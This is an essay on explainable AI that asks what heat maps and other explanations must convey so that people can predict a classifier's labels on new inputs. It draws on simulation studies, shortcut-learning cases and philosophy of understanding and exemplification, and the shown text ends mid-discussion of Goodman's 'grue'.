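# What explanations must supply for people to generalise to unseen instances of a model's behaviour

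## Explaining one prediction and understanding how a model treats a class of inputs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. It exists because many models, especially neural networks, learn their rules from data, and even their developers cannot read those rules from the finished system. Most XAI techniques explain how a single output came about, but people tend to apply the explanation to other inputs too. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) argue in *EXSUM* that people rarely study an explanation to learn about one specific input. They want to know something about many inputs, such as whether the model depends on a spurious correlation or discriminates against a protected group. An explanation can be entirely right about one output and still leave its reader unable to predict what the model will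 do on other inputs.

### A photograph labelled "robin"

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Suppose a classifier for bird photographs labels a picture "robin". The picture and its label are one instance of the model's behaviour. If someone asks why this picture got the label, the answer could be that a patch of orange-red pixels near the middle raised the score for "robin" more than anything else in the frame. If they ask what the classifier typically relies on when it gives that label, the patch in one picture is weak evidence, because the classifier may also label photographs "robin" when they show the bird from behind or half hidden by leaves.

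Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished knowing why a model rejected a particular loan application from knowing which patterns are present in general. They suggested that general knowledge may matter when the aim is science or bias detection, while the reasons for a particular decision help someone who needs that decision justified.

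An explanation method takes a model, and usually an input, and produces an account of the model's behaviour. This account is often an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts from the classifier's score for the label, s(x), and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the score among the units that fed into that layer, until every pixel p holds a share Rₚ. The shares add up to the original score, so Σ Rₚ = s(x). Drawn over the picture, they form a heat map, or saliency map. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, class this method as local because it explains an individual decision. They call methods global if they characterise the model's behaviour more generally, for instance by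 synthesising an image that maximises the score for a class.

A target class is a label that the classifier can assign. Its members are the images that receive the label, whatever they show, so the class "hummingbird" can differ a good deal from the set of pictures of real hummingbirds. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, studied classifiers for ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. Four of these classifiers gave the label "hummingbird" to pictures of a bird feeder without a hummingbird, including some with bees on the feeder. The feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird pictures in the training set, and the classifiers had learned to associate it with the label. The target class is therefore closer to the set of images that contain a hummingbird or a feeder than to the set that contain a hummingbird. An ornithologist predicting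 the classifiers' labels would go wrong on images that contain a feeder but no hummingbird.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) treats an explanation as a rule that predicts a model's responses. Its first candidate rule, for a robin classifier, is that the output is positive exactly when the image shows a robin. The accuracy of a rule's predictions measures how faithful the rule is to the model. This accuracy depends on the distribution of images used to measure it, so a rule can do well on one collection of photographs and badly on another.

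Class-level understanding means knowing which features a model typically relies on to give a certain output, well enough to predict its output on new inputs. It comes in degrees. A modern image classifier probably uses more features than a person could hold in mind, so someone who can predict its output in ordinary cases but not unusual ones already has a fair amount of this understanding. The definition also applies to models that don't classify images. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two such models. One classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and its features are words and phrases. The other predicts from a table of personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and its features are columns such as age or occupation.

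### Three distinctions that come apart

People often conflate three distinctions when they discuss explanations: whether someone wants to understand one prediction or how the model treats a class of inputs, whether the method is local or global, and whether the resulting explanation is faithful, generalisable, both or neither.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses a ship classifier to show how explaining one prediction differs from explaining how a model treats a class. The wheelhouse matters most in some pictures, and the sails or the bow in others, so a heat map of one sailing boat explains the prediction for that boat but explains little about how the classifier treats ships in general. Averaging the heat maps does not help, because the average highlights the centre of the image, which does not explain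 the prediction for any particular ship. The difference arises because the features that matter to a non-linear model can change from one input to the next. A linear model computes a weighted sum, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c, with the same weights for every input, so one explanation of the weights applies to all inputs.

The choice of method does not determine which of these accounts a person ends up with. Lapuschkin and colleagues built a class-level account from explanations of single predictions. They computed heat maps for the horse pictures in a standard dataset, used an algorithm to group the maps by similarity, and found four strategies behind the label "horse". One responded to a horse and rider, and another to wooden hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two responded to a source tag printed on the picture, one in portrait format and the other in landscape. No single heat map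 showed all four strategies, but someone who has only the list of four cannot tell which one produced the label on a given photograph.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what determines the model's output, and generalisable if a person can apply it to inputs other than the one it was made for. A heat map may correctly mark the pixels behind the label "robin" in one photograph, but the next photograph has different content at those positions, so the viewer must first decide what the marked pixels showed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) describes a portrait of a 20-year-old that a model labels "young adult", with the teeth highlighted. The cue may be the whiteness of the teeth or the smile, and the map is correct in either case. Without knowing which it is, the viewer cannot predict how the model would label a young person who smiles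 with stained teeth.

An explanation that scores words can also fail to show how a model treats other inputs, even though words seem easier to generalise from because they come with names. Zhou and colleagues examined a positive film review in which the word "memorable" had the highest score, 0.48, under an attribution method called SHAP. The score was correct for that one sentence, and a reader might infer from it that strongly positive words push the model strongly towards a positive verdict. Zhou and colleagues turned this inference into a rule that any word a sentiment scale rates above "memorable" should score at least 0.48. The rule held for 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it hold for about 90%, they had to lower the bound to −0.01, which shows only that such words seldom count noticeably against a positive verdict.

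People can also predict a model's outputs without knowing what determines them. Someone who knows only that the bird classifier is accurate can predict most of its outputs on new, ordinary photographs by naming the bird.

### Testing by prediction

Such forecasts complicate the usual way of measuring understanding, which is to test whether a person who has seen an explanation of the model's output for x can predict what the model will do with an unseen input x′. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) calls this person a meta-predictor, someone who predicts the predictor, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies the same idea to explanations of vision models. An explanation that people like scores nothing on this measure if it doesn't improve their predictions.

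Researchers call these simulation tests and run them in two forms. In a forward test, people see examples with explanations and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

The forward and counterfactual tasks both go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose versions differed from those now in use. In their forward task, people saw an explanation together with the input whose output they had to predict. Hase and Bansal objected that many explanations reveal the output. For example, LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple linear formula, shows the predicted probability. They therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual task, people had to say how to change an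 input to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal changed the inputs themselves and asked people to predict the output, which is easier to run at scale.

In their forward test, participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs, predict the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, return to the same examples with explanations added, and then predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. They cannot consult the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, participants predict the outputs for edited inputs in both rounds, and they see explanations of the originals only in the second. One original was the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model rated positive. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's rating changed to negative.

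Two controls prevent participants from doing well just by naming the bird. The original inputs include equal numbers of the model's mistakes and successes, so a participant gains nothing by always giving the true label. When an input is edited, the model's output is as likely to change as to stay the same.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) formalises the counterfactual test. A predictor P predicts the model's output on a counterfactual input x′, first from the original input x and the model's output y, then from x, y and the explanation e. The simulatability gain is P's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) computes this gain for both human participants and language models acting as predictors. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* divides by the baseline accuracy instead of subtracting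 it, so a rise from 60% to 75% is reported as 1.25 rather than 15 points.

Some explanations imply nothing about x′. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls such an input unsimulatable and measures precision only on simulatable inputs. The distinction is not always clear. The paper's annotators disagreed over whether an explanation about the lifespans of monkeys and humans implied an answer to a question about turtles and sharks. Hase and Bansal require a prediction for every input, so a very narrow explanation gets no credit for the cases it leaves open.

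### The watermark classifier

Suppose the bird classifier comes in two versions. The plain robin classifier gives the label "robin" to pictures with an orange-red breast. The watermark classifier learned from a collection in which one photographer had supplied a fifth of the robin pictures, all with a watermark, and it responds to either the breast or the watermark. Let b be 1 when an orange-red breast is visible and 0 otherwise, and let w be the same for the watermark. The watermark classifier's score for "robin" is s = 2b + 3w, and it gives the label whenever s is at least 2.

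A person now sees one photograph, a robin without a watermark, together with its heat map. The score is 2, and the heat map correctly assigns all of it to the breast. The absent watermark contributed nothing, and covering the breast would remove the label. The person concludes that the classifier relies on the breast, and uses that conclusion to make some forecasts.

| Unseen photograph | b | w | Score | Forecast | Output |
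|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin on a lawn | 1 | 0 | 2 | robin | robin |
| Bullfinch with a reddish breast | 1 | 0 | 2 | robin | robin |
| Blackbird | 0 | 0 | 0 | not robin | not robin |
| Blackbird, watermarked | 0 | 1 | 3 | not robin | robin |
| Empty feeder, watermarked | 0 | 1 | 3 | not robin | robin |

The bullfinch forecast counts as a success because the task is to predict the model's label, not to name the bird. The last two forecasts fail, and studying the heat map more closely would not have helped, because the plain robin classifier could produce exactly the same map for that photograph.

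A simulation test could miss the error too. The watermark appears only on robins in the training collection, so a forward test with pictures from that collection would reveal the error only on watermarked robins seen from behind. A counterfactual test that recolours the breast brown would confirm the person's belief. To reveal the error, the test has to include an image with the watermark and without the breast.

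A heat map of a watermarked picture does not always help either. If the watermark lies across a twig in the lower left corner, the map will correctly mark that corner, but a viewer may think the model is responding to the twig and expect it to predict "robin" for any blackbird on a branch.

The toy example is based on a real case. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found that pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the model's output from "car" to "horse". They call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the output of a neural network with excellent accuracy on the same benchmark hardly changed.

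Looking at more heat maps slowly reduces the risk of missing a shortcut. Delzer and Bender point out that valid-looking heat maps for individual predictions cannot establish that a model avoids shortcuts, because not every input contains the misleading feature. If a fifth of the robin pictures carry the watermark, the chance that n of them drawn at random all lack it is 0.8ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 14. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports watermarks in 90 of 1,300 training images for ImageNet's class "granny smith", and a classifier that had learned to associate such text with the apple. At that rate, it would take 42 pictures to bring the chance below 5% for one class and one suspect feature.

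Researchers themselves have underestimated how many classes a watermark can affect. Earlier work had tied Chinese watermarks in ImageNet to the class "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of Chinese characters to 998 images and measured how well each class score separated the marked copies from the originals in 20 widely used networks. "Monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" were also sensitive to the characters, and GoogLeNet, one of the networks tested, had 285 sensitive classes out of 1,000.

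## Understanding as the ability to judge new cases

The person who studied the robin's heat map had a correct account of why the watermark classifier labelled that photograph as it did, but still got two of five forecasts wrong. Whether this person understood the label depends on what understanding is. Philosophers have mostly discussed that question using examples from science and everyday life, and many of them connect understanding with the ability to reason about other cases.

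To understand why a model gave an output, a person has to grasp how the output depends on features of the input. Someone who grasps this can tell, at least roughly, what the output would be if the features were different, and can therefore judge similar inputs and imagined ones. So an explanation that leaves its reader unable to judge such inputs has not produced understanding, even if all of it is true.

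### Knowing a cause and grasping a dependence

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm retells a story by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard about a house that burns down while the family is out. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says the wiring was faulty. The chief is reliable and the boy believes him, so the boy seems to know the cause. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why the house burned down.

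The philosopher Alison Hills gives a similar example about morality. Someone learns from a trustworthy authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. This person may have no answer when asked about fish or animals kept in better conditions. Hills thinks they can know the reason without understanding it. A person who learns from a reliable tool that a classifier labelled a bird "robin" because of its breast is in much the same position if they can't say what the classifier would do with a bullfinch.

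Grimm defends the older view that understanding why something happened is simply knowing its cause. He thinks the examples look like counterexamples only because Pritchard and Hills take this knowledge to be belief in a sentence of the form "p because of q". He compares knowing a cause with knowing a sum. Someone who trusts a calculator can know that 207 + 86 = 293, and can also learn on trust that this is necessarily so, without seeing that the sum could not be anything else. Seeing this means grasping a relation between the numbers, which the sentence only describes. Similarly, grasping a cause means seeing which changes would lead to other changes and which would make no difference.

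The philosopher of science James Woodward calls questions that test this ability "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applies them to global warming. A person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are largely responsible knows why the Earth is warming. But they do not understand why it is warming unless they can also say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

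Woodward's theory of causation makes the idea more exact. X causes Y if changing X, without separately changing the variables that connect it to Y, changes Y across a variety of circumstances. In the watermark classifier, covering the breast on an unmarked picture lowers the score from 2 to 0 and removes the label. On a watermarked picture, the same change lowers the score from 5 to 3, which is still enough for the label. Someone who knows only the result for the unmarked picture understands part of the dependence, and will wrongly predict that the watermarked picture loses its label too.

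Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, builds Woodward's idea into a definition meant for AI systems. A person understands why something is the case if they grasp an explanation of it, which means accepting information about the relevant causal patterns and being able to exploit and manipulate it. Fleisher offers this as a sufficient condition, leaving open whether people can reach understanding in other ways.

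### What someone who understands can do

In *Understanding Why* (2015), Hills describes grasping as having the relationship between a fact and its reason under one's control, and divides this control into abilities. In the table, p is the fact that the classifier labelled a photograph "robin", q is the reason, that the photograph shows an orange-red breast, and p′ and q′ are a similar fact and its reason.

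| Ability | With the robin classifier |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Follows an account of how the breast raised the score |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Tells a colleague why the photograph got its label |
| Conclude p from q | Hears that the photograph shows the breast, and expects "robin" |
| Conclude p′ from q′ | Hears that a bullfinch photograph shows a reddish breast, and expects "robin" |
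| Given p, supply q | Hears that the photograph got the label, and points to the breast |
| Given p′, supply q′ | Hears that the bullfinch photograph got the label, and points to its breast |

The bullfinch rows concern a photograph that the original explanation did not mention. A simulation test checks whether a person can work out the bullfinch's label from its breast, but not whether they could explain the label once they knew it. Someone could therefore pass with only some of the abilities on Hills's list.

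Other philosophers have proposed related definitions. Rancourt (2016), in *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, says that people understand a subject if they can extract the relevant information and use it, with the relevant cognitive capacities, to answer questions in that subject. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, says that people understand why something is so only if they have a representation of a successful explanation and can use it to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. A loan applicant who knows that a low income caused the refusal, but can't work out whether to apply again after a pay rise, would not meet Smith's requirement.

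Philosophers disagree about whether these abilities separate understanding from knowledge. Morita (2024) discusses a reply by Sullivan, who holds that people need the abilities on Hills's list even to know a proposition. If Sullivan is right, the boy in Pritchard's story doesn't fully know that faulty wiring caused the fire. Both Hills and Sullivan would deny that someone without the abilities understands, so the argument about explanations holds on either view.

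A wrong forecast suggests that a person lacks understanding but doesn't prove it, because they may have been tired or missed the watermark. People can also understand things they cannot put into words. Páez cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, which can show someone why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. That person may be unable to state the explanation, which is a reason not to require people to explain something in their own words to count as understanding it. But they could probably say how the planet will appear to move next, so a prediction test might detect understanding that an interview would miss.

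The argument also allows that an explanation can fail to produce understanding and still be an explanation. Skow (2020), in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, argues that philosophers cannot evaluate theories of explanation by the slogan that explanation is whatever produces understanding. The fire chief's answer was a correct explanation, but the boy needed to know more about electricity to benefit from it. Whether an explanation of a model produces understanding also depends partly on what its reader already knows.

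### Memorisers, label-knowers and people who cannot compute the rule

If people show understanding by judging new cases correctly, it matters whether they could also do this without understanding, or be unable to do it even though they understand.

Someone who has memorised the labels that the watermark classifier gave to 10,000 photographs can't tell from those labels alone how it will label a new one. A test on unseen inputs easily detects this kind of memorising.

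A complete table is harder to dismiss. The output of the watermark classifier depends on two yes-or-no features, so a table of four rows covers every possible photograph. Anyone who knows the four rows can easily see that either feature is enough for the label, so knowing the table is little different from knowing the rule. With 20 yes-or-no features, the table would have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. A person who remembered every row could pass any forward test. But to say why an input got its label, they would have to compare its row with others, starting with the 20 rows that differ from it in a single feature. Until they made such comparisons, they could not supply the reasons on Hills's list.

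A person could predict a model's outputs perfectly by memorising them, so perfect prediction is not quite the same as understanding. This hardly affects experiments with photographs or sentences, because nobody can memorise the model's output for every possible photograph or sentence.

A more realistic problem is the label-knower, who predicts the classifier's output by naming the bird. If the classifier is right about 95% of the time on ordinary photographs, the label-knower's predictions will be right about 95% of the time too. If someone pastes the watermark onto a picture of a blackbird, the label-knower will wrongly expect "blackbird". If someone recolours the breast of an unmarked robin brown, the label-knower will recognise the bird by its shape and wrongly expect "robin".

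Páez discusses a distinction from psychology between mechanistic and functional understanding. We understand an alarm clock's beep mechanistically if we know that a circuit closed, and functionally if we know that its owner set it to go off at seven. The label-knower understands the classifier functionally, as a device for recognising birds. Páez thinks that people who settle for this kind of understanding treat the model as an oracle. They cannot tell whether the patterns it learned from past data will hold in new data.

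The label-knower correctly believes that the model's output usually matches the species in the picture. This belief applies to a wide range of photographs and would help someone sort holiday pictures. But it doesn't identify the features that the output depends on, so the label-knower predicts the wrong output for pictures that the classifier gets wrong. In a test where half the inputs are the model's mistakes, as in Hase and Bansal's experiments, the label-knower's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

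Other people, conversely, have the rule but cannot use it. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez criticises a proposal by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) that would put people in this position. Under this proposal, one can explain a neural network's label for an image by listing all the network's weights and connections, the input values, and the rule that the most probable class becomes the output. The label then follows by deduction. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher accept that a very long explanation may be harder to understand, but think it is still an explanation.

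Páez objects that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings may fit the training data equally well. This objection seems weak, because a developer who has the finished model can read the weights from the file, even if nobody could work them out from the data. Páez's other objection is stronger. Each input goes through so many non-linear steps that knowing the weights does not tell a person how features of the input affect the output. Someone who had every weight would still need to run the network on a computer to find out whether it would label a bullfinch "robin", and they still would not understand why it gave that label.

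In less extreme cases, a person can grasp a rule without being able to calculate with it. Someone who has seen the watermark classifier's formula, s = 2b + 3w, but is bad at sums might not be able to work out a particular photograph's score. They may still realise that the breast or the watermark is enough on its own, which is all they need to predict the label. A person who could do the sum with a pencil but not in their head seems to understand the classifier perfectly well. Rancourt's definition handles both kinds of case because it requires the capacities relevant to the questions, and predicting a label takes different capacities from predicting an exact score.

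### From one prediction to a class

If Hills's list is right, a person understands a single prediction only if they can also judge some similar inputs. This makes it harder to distinguish understanding one prediction from understanding how a model treats a class.

Philosophers make a related distinction between understanding why something is the case, which concerns a particular fact, and what Jonathan Kvanvig calls objectual understanding, which concerns a whole subject, such as a system or a body of knowledge. Explanations of single outputs seem to aim at the first, and accounts of a whole model at the second. Páez, following Grimm, argues that understanding why is a local form of objectual understanding. People can answer what-if questions about global warming only if they know something about how the atmosphere works, and he argues that they can likewise answer what-if questions about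 one output only if they have some objectual understanding of the model.

On this view, understanding one prediction differs from understanding a class of predictions largely in the range of new cases a person can judge. In the horse classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, one strategy relied on a source tag and another on a horse with its rider. Someone who understands that the tag produced the label on one photograph can reasonably predict the label on other tagged photographs, perhaps even a tagged photograph of a car. But they still don't know what the classifier does with an untagged picture of a horse and rider, so they don't understand the whole class.

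How far an explanation applies depends on which cases count as similar, and this differs between models. The watermark classifier gives different labels to two copies of a blackbird photograph when only one has a small watermark, though the copies look almost the same to a person. It gives the same label to a robin and a bullfinch, which a birdwatcher would easily tell apart. To apply an explanation to similar cases, people need to know which similarities affect the model's output. An example can help with this only if the viewer can tell which of its features matter.

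According to the philosopher Catherine Elgin, understanding can vary in breadth, depth, facticity and sense of significance. Someone who knows about both the breast and the watermark has a broader understanding of the classifier than someone who knows only about the breast. Someone who also knows how the two combine into a score has a deeper understanding. Facticity is the extent to which a person's beliefs are true, so it is low in someone who attributes the label to the colour of the beak. Sense of significance is the ability to judge how much each fact matters. A person who knows both cues but supposes that most "robin" labels come from the watermark has a poor sense of significance, because only a fifth of the robin pictures in the training collection carry it.

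Someone could understand many single predictions and still lack a sense of significance. They might understand one prediction from each of the four horse strategies and be able to recognise the features behind all of them. But if nobody had told them how common each strategy was, they could not say what the classifier typically relies on. Class-level understanding includes that knowledge, so it requires more than understanding separate predictions.

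### Whether a false account can give understanding

Facticity is the most disputed of Elgin's dimensions, because many philosophers think that understanding why something happened requires a true explanation. Pritchard says that someone who wrongly believes vandals burned down a house cannot understand why it burned. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say the engineer cannot understand why the bridge fell. Some philosophers therefore require only the central claims of an explanation to be true. Elgin goes further and calls the useful idealisations of science "felicitous falsehoods".

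Páez also gives the example of an underground railway map. The map misrepresents the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, which makes it easier to read. It must show the right lines, stations and interchanges, because passengers use it to plan routes. Someone who used the same map to estimate walking distances could get them badly wrong. Whether a false representation is accurate enough depends on the questions people use it to answer.

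The dispute matters for AI because many explanations of models are deliberate simplifications. A surrogate model is a simpler model M, such as a short decision tree, that imitates a complex model f, so that M(x) ≈ f(x). Páez argues that surrogate models are the best way to understand an opaque model, and that people need them even to understand its individual decisions. He says a surrogate should match the original as closely as possible, its limitations should be clear, and its intended users should be able to comprehend it. In his later chapter, he judges understanding by how successfully a person can use the system.

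He is less favourable to tools that let people alter an input and watch the output change. In his view, generalisations made this way have a very weak inductive base, whereas real counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs also rests on pairs of inputs and outputs. The tree may rest on many more pairs, and its makers can measure how often it agrees with the network, but it need not contain any information about the network's internal workings.

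Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Páez quotes, argues that explanations of this kind must be wrong, because if one matched the original model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. Her argument is convincing for a surrogate that covers every input, but it does not apply to claims about only some inputs. The claim "Every picture with the watermark gets the label 'robin'" is exactly true of the watermark classifier, yet it could not replace the classifier because it gives no answer for pictures without the watermark.

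Fleisher calls a stronger version of this criticism the rationalization objection. Babic and colleagues (2021) argued that explanations generated after the fact need not give the actual reasons for a prediction, and that they leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. As Fleisher reconstructs the argument, these explanations use a second model that computes a different function from the original and does not always reproduce its outputs, and an explanation with both defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher accepts that the explanations have these defects but rejects the claim that such explanations probably fail to provide significant understanding.

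His reason is that successful scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as though its molecules did not interact. They do, and the more complicated van der Waals equation is accurate in a wider range of conditions, but students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases. Biologists have explained why vampire bats share food by modelling an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but these assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing.

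Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in these models and argues that LIME has them too. LIME covers up parts of an input in various combinations, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula is simple enough for people to work through. LIME also greys out the regions that made little difference, much as the gas law sets the interaction between molecules to zero to show that it can be ignored. Finally, it concentrates on small changes to the input, which are often the ones people care about. A loan applicant, for example, can act on learning that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision. Fleisher grants that simplicity alone proves little, since anyone can make up a simple false model, and he requires that an idealised model also predict well.

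The watermark classifier shows why he is right to reject the added claim. The rule "robin if the picture shows an orange-red breast or the watermark" contains no scores or weights, so it works differently from the classifier, but it gives the same label for every picture. The simpler rule "robin if the picture shows an orange-red breast" is also unfaithful to the classifier's outputs, but only for watermarked pictures that don't show the breast. A person who knows this limit can use the simpler rule and understand a good deal about the classifier, while someone who doesn't know it will make the same mistake as the reader of the heat map.

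The comparison with the gas law is weaker on this point. Scientists know when the law is roughly accurate, and a competent user knows that real molecules interact. Someone looking at a partly greyed-out photograph may think the grey regions never matter, but Fleisher notes that LIME treats features as unimportant only for inputs close to the original. LIME also makes its altered versions by covering parts of the picture, so no version of an unmarked robin would contain a watermark. Its formula could match the classifier on all of these versions and still not help the viewer predict how the classifier would label a watermarked blackbird.

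Páez quotes a similar warning from Mittelstadt and colleagues (2019) that users need to know where an approximation is accurate and where it is not. A local approximation may mislead people who do not know its limits.

Some philosophers would not call these simplifications explanations. Durán, for example, holds that current XAI models do not qualify as genuine explanations, according to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024). Even if he is right, a simplified account may still help people judge new cases, which a genuine explanation may fail to do.

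Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle to understanding a model through a simplified account. He concedes that existing methods may often fall short in practice, because some are vulnerable to manipulation, and LIME and SHAP can pick out different features as the most important for the same output. If one method picks out the breast and the other a twig, their readers will disagree about what removing only the twig would do. Running the model on the altered picture would show which reader had the better account of this prediction.

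## How one example can stand for cases not shown

When someone uses the explanation of one photograph's label to predict how a classifier will label others, they are treating that photograph as an example. The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out a theory of how examples work in *Languages of Art* (1968), and Catherine Elgin applied it to science, most fully in *True Enough* (2017). Both use the term "exemplification" for the relation between an example and the features it illustrates.

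### The swatch and the paint card

A tailor's swatch is a small piece of cloth that customers use to choose material. In *Ways of Worldmaking*, Goodman tells of a Mrs Tricias who picks a swatch for her sofa and insists that the material be exactly like it. The shop delivers several hundred pieces, each two inches by three, with zigzag edges. Some months later she chooses a chocolate cupcake at a bakery and orders enough for fifty guests. The bakery, having heard about the sofa, sends one huge cake.

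The swatch is an example of a colour and a texture but not of a size. The cupcake is an example of a size too, but not of a baking date, since Mrs Tricias would not have wanted cakes baked on the same day as the one she saw two weeks earlier. The same object can also be an example of different features at different times. If someone asks what an upholsterer's swatch is and Goodman holds one up, its size and zigzag edges now count.

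An object can exemplify only features that it has, or "instantiates" in the theory's terms. A swatch of seersucker cannot exemplify herringbone tweed, as Elgin (2011) points out in *Making Manifest*. Words and other symbols, however, can stand for things whose features they lack. *Understanding via exemplification in XAI* (Mann, 2024), which applies the theory to image classifiers, uses the example of a pencil. People can agree that the pencil stands for a robin, but it cannot exemplify the red of a robin's breast unless it is that red.

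An example must refer to a feature as well as have it, which in practice means that people use the object to draw attention to the feature. All paint is viscous, so every painting has viscosity, but most paintings don't draw attention to it. Jackson Pollock's *Number One* does, with its clots and spatters, so Elgin says that it exemplifies viscosity while most others merely have it. A photograph of a robin on a birch tree can likewise be an example of the class "robin" or of the class "birch". Mann thinks this ambiguity rarely causes trouble in XAI, because people consult an explanation with a question already in mind.

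Exemplification is also selective. An object has indefinitely many features but exemplifies only a few of them, which need not be the most noticeable. Elgin describes a factory process whose most obvious feature is its noise, but which during a safety inspection may exemplify a barely detectable weakness that a saboteur could exploit.

An object's other features can distract people from the one it is meant to show, so it often helps to make an example specially. Nuclear reactors give off a brilliant blue light called Cherenkov radiation, but a paint company that wanted to show customers this blue would print a card. The card is easy to get hold of, and its colour is almost the only interesting thing about it.

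### Which features carry over

An example helps people judge new cases because it can stand for a whole set of things. In Elgin's definition, an example typifies a set when it exemplifies a feature that all and only the members of that set share. If a photograph exemplifies an orange-red breast, it typifies every photograph that shows such a breast. That set includes the photograph of the bullfinch and excludes one of a robin seen from behind. If the same photograph exemplifies birch bark instead, it typifies every photograph that shows birch bark.

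The viewer therefore has to interpret the example. Elgin sorts an example's features into three kinds. Exemplified features are the ones to carry over to new cases. Inert features, like the typeface of a label, are irrelevant. Scaffolding features, such as the small arrows in a field guide, help the viewer find the exemplified features but do not carry over themselves. When a heat map is laid over a photograph, its colours are scaffolding. If the heat map marked a robin's breast in red, a viewer could easily confuse that red with the red of the plumage, which is the only one that carries over to new photographs.

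Whether a feature of an example is inert depends on how people use the example. In *Exemplification*, Elgin discusses Goodman's comparison between an electrocardiogram, which records a patient's heartbeat as a line, and a Hokusai drawing that contains an identical line. A cardiologist ignores the line's thickness and colour, but both may matter to someone looking at the drawing. Cardiologists agree on this convention in advance, whereas people who see a heat map for the first time may not know whether the intensity of its colours means anything.

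Elgin uses the term "stage setting" for whatever helps people interpret an example. An ornithologist showing people a robin can point to its breast, or put it beside a red-breasted flycatcher so that the differences stand out. Stage setting can also leave something out, as when musicians audition behind a curtain so that the judges attend to the playing and cannot see the performer's race or gender.

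### Two ways to misread an example

Mrs Tricias's suppliers carried over the wrong feature. Someone who thinks the classifier responds to the twig rather than the watermark over it makes the same mistake. They take the twig as the exemplified feature and ignore the watermark, so they think the example stands for photographs of twigs.

A viewer who picks the right feature may still misjudge how much that feature can vary. When a naturalist points to a plant as an example of goldenrod, her companions may see that its colour and shape matter but not know how much another plant can differ and still be goldenrod. Similarly, the robin photograph shows only one shade of orange-red, so the viewer has to guess whether the classifier would accept the pinker breast of a bullfinch.

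It can also be unclear which cases share an example's features. A mining inspector who collects air from a shaft knows that it represents air with the same mixture of gases, but needs to know whether that means the air in the whole mine or only at one depth. Elgin makes the same point about opinion polls. A poll certainly represents the people who share the opinions given in it, but this is uninformative. It is more informative to claim that the poll represents likely voters, though this could be wrong. Mann applies this to the robin picture, which typifies pictures with a reddish breast and face. These might be all the pictures labelled "robin", the typical ones or a small minority. A viewer usually cannot tell which from the picture alone, because it depends on how somebody chose or generated the picture.

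It is easy to confuse the claim that a classifier gives a label to every picture with a certain feature with the claim that every picture given the label has the feature. In the watermark classifier, the first claim is true of the label "robin" and an orange-red breast, but the second is false because a watermarked blackbird is also labelled "robin". Someone who has learned only the first claim can predict the label whenever an orange-red breast is visible. To predict the label when that feature is missing, they would need something like the second claim.

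### Grue

Looking at more examples would not be enough to avoid these mistakes, because examples alone cannot settle which feature to extend to new cases. Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

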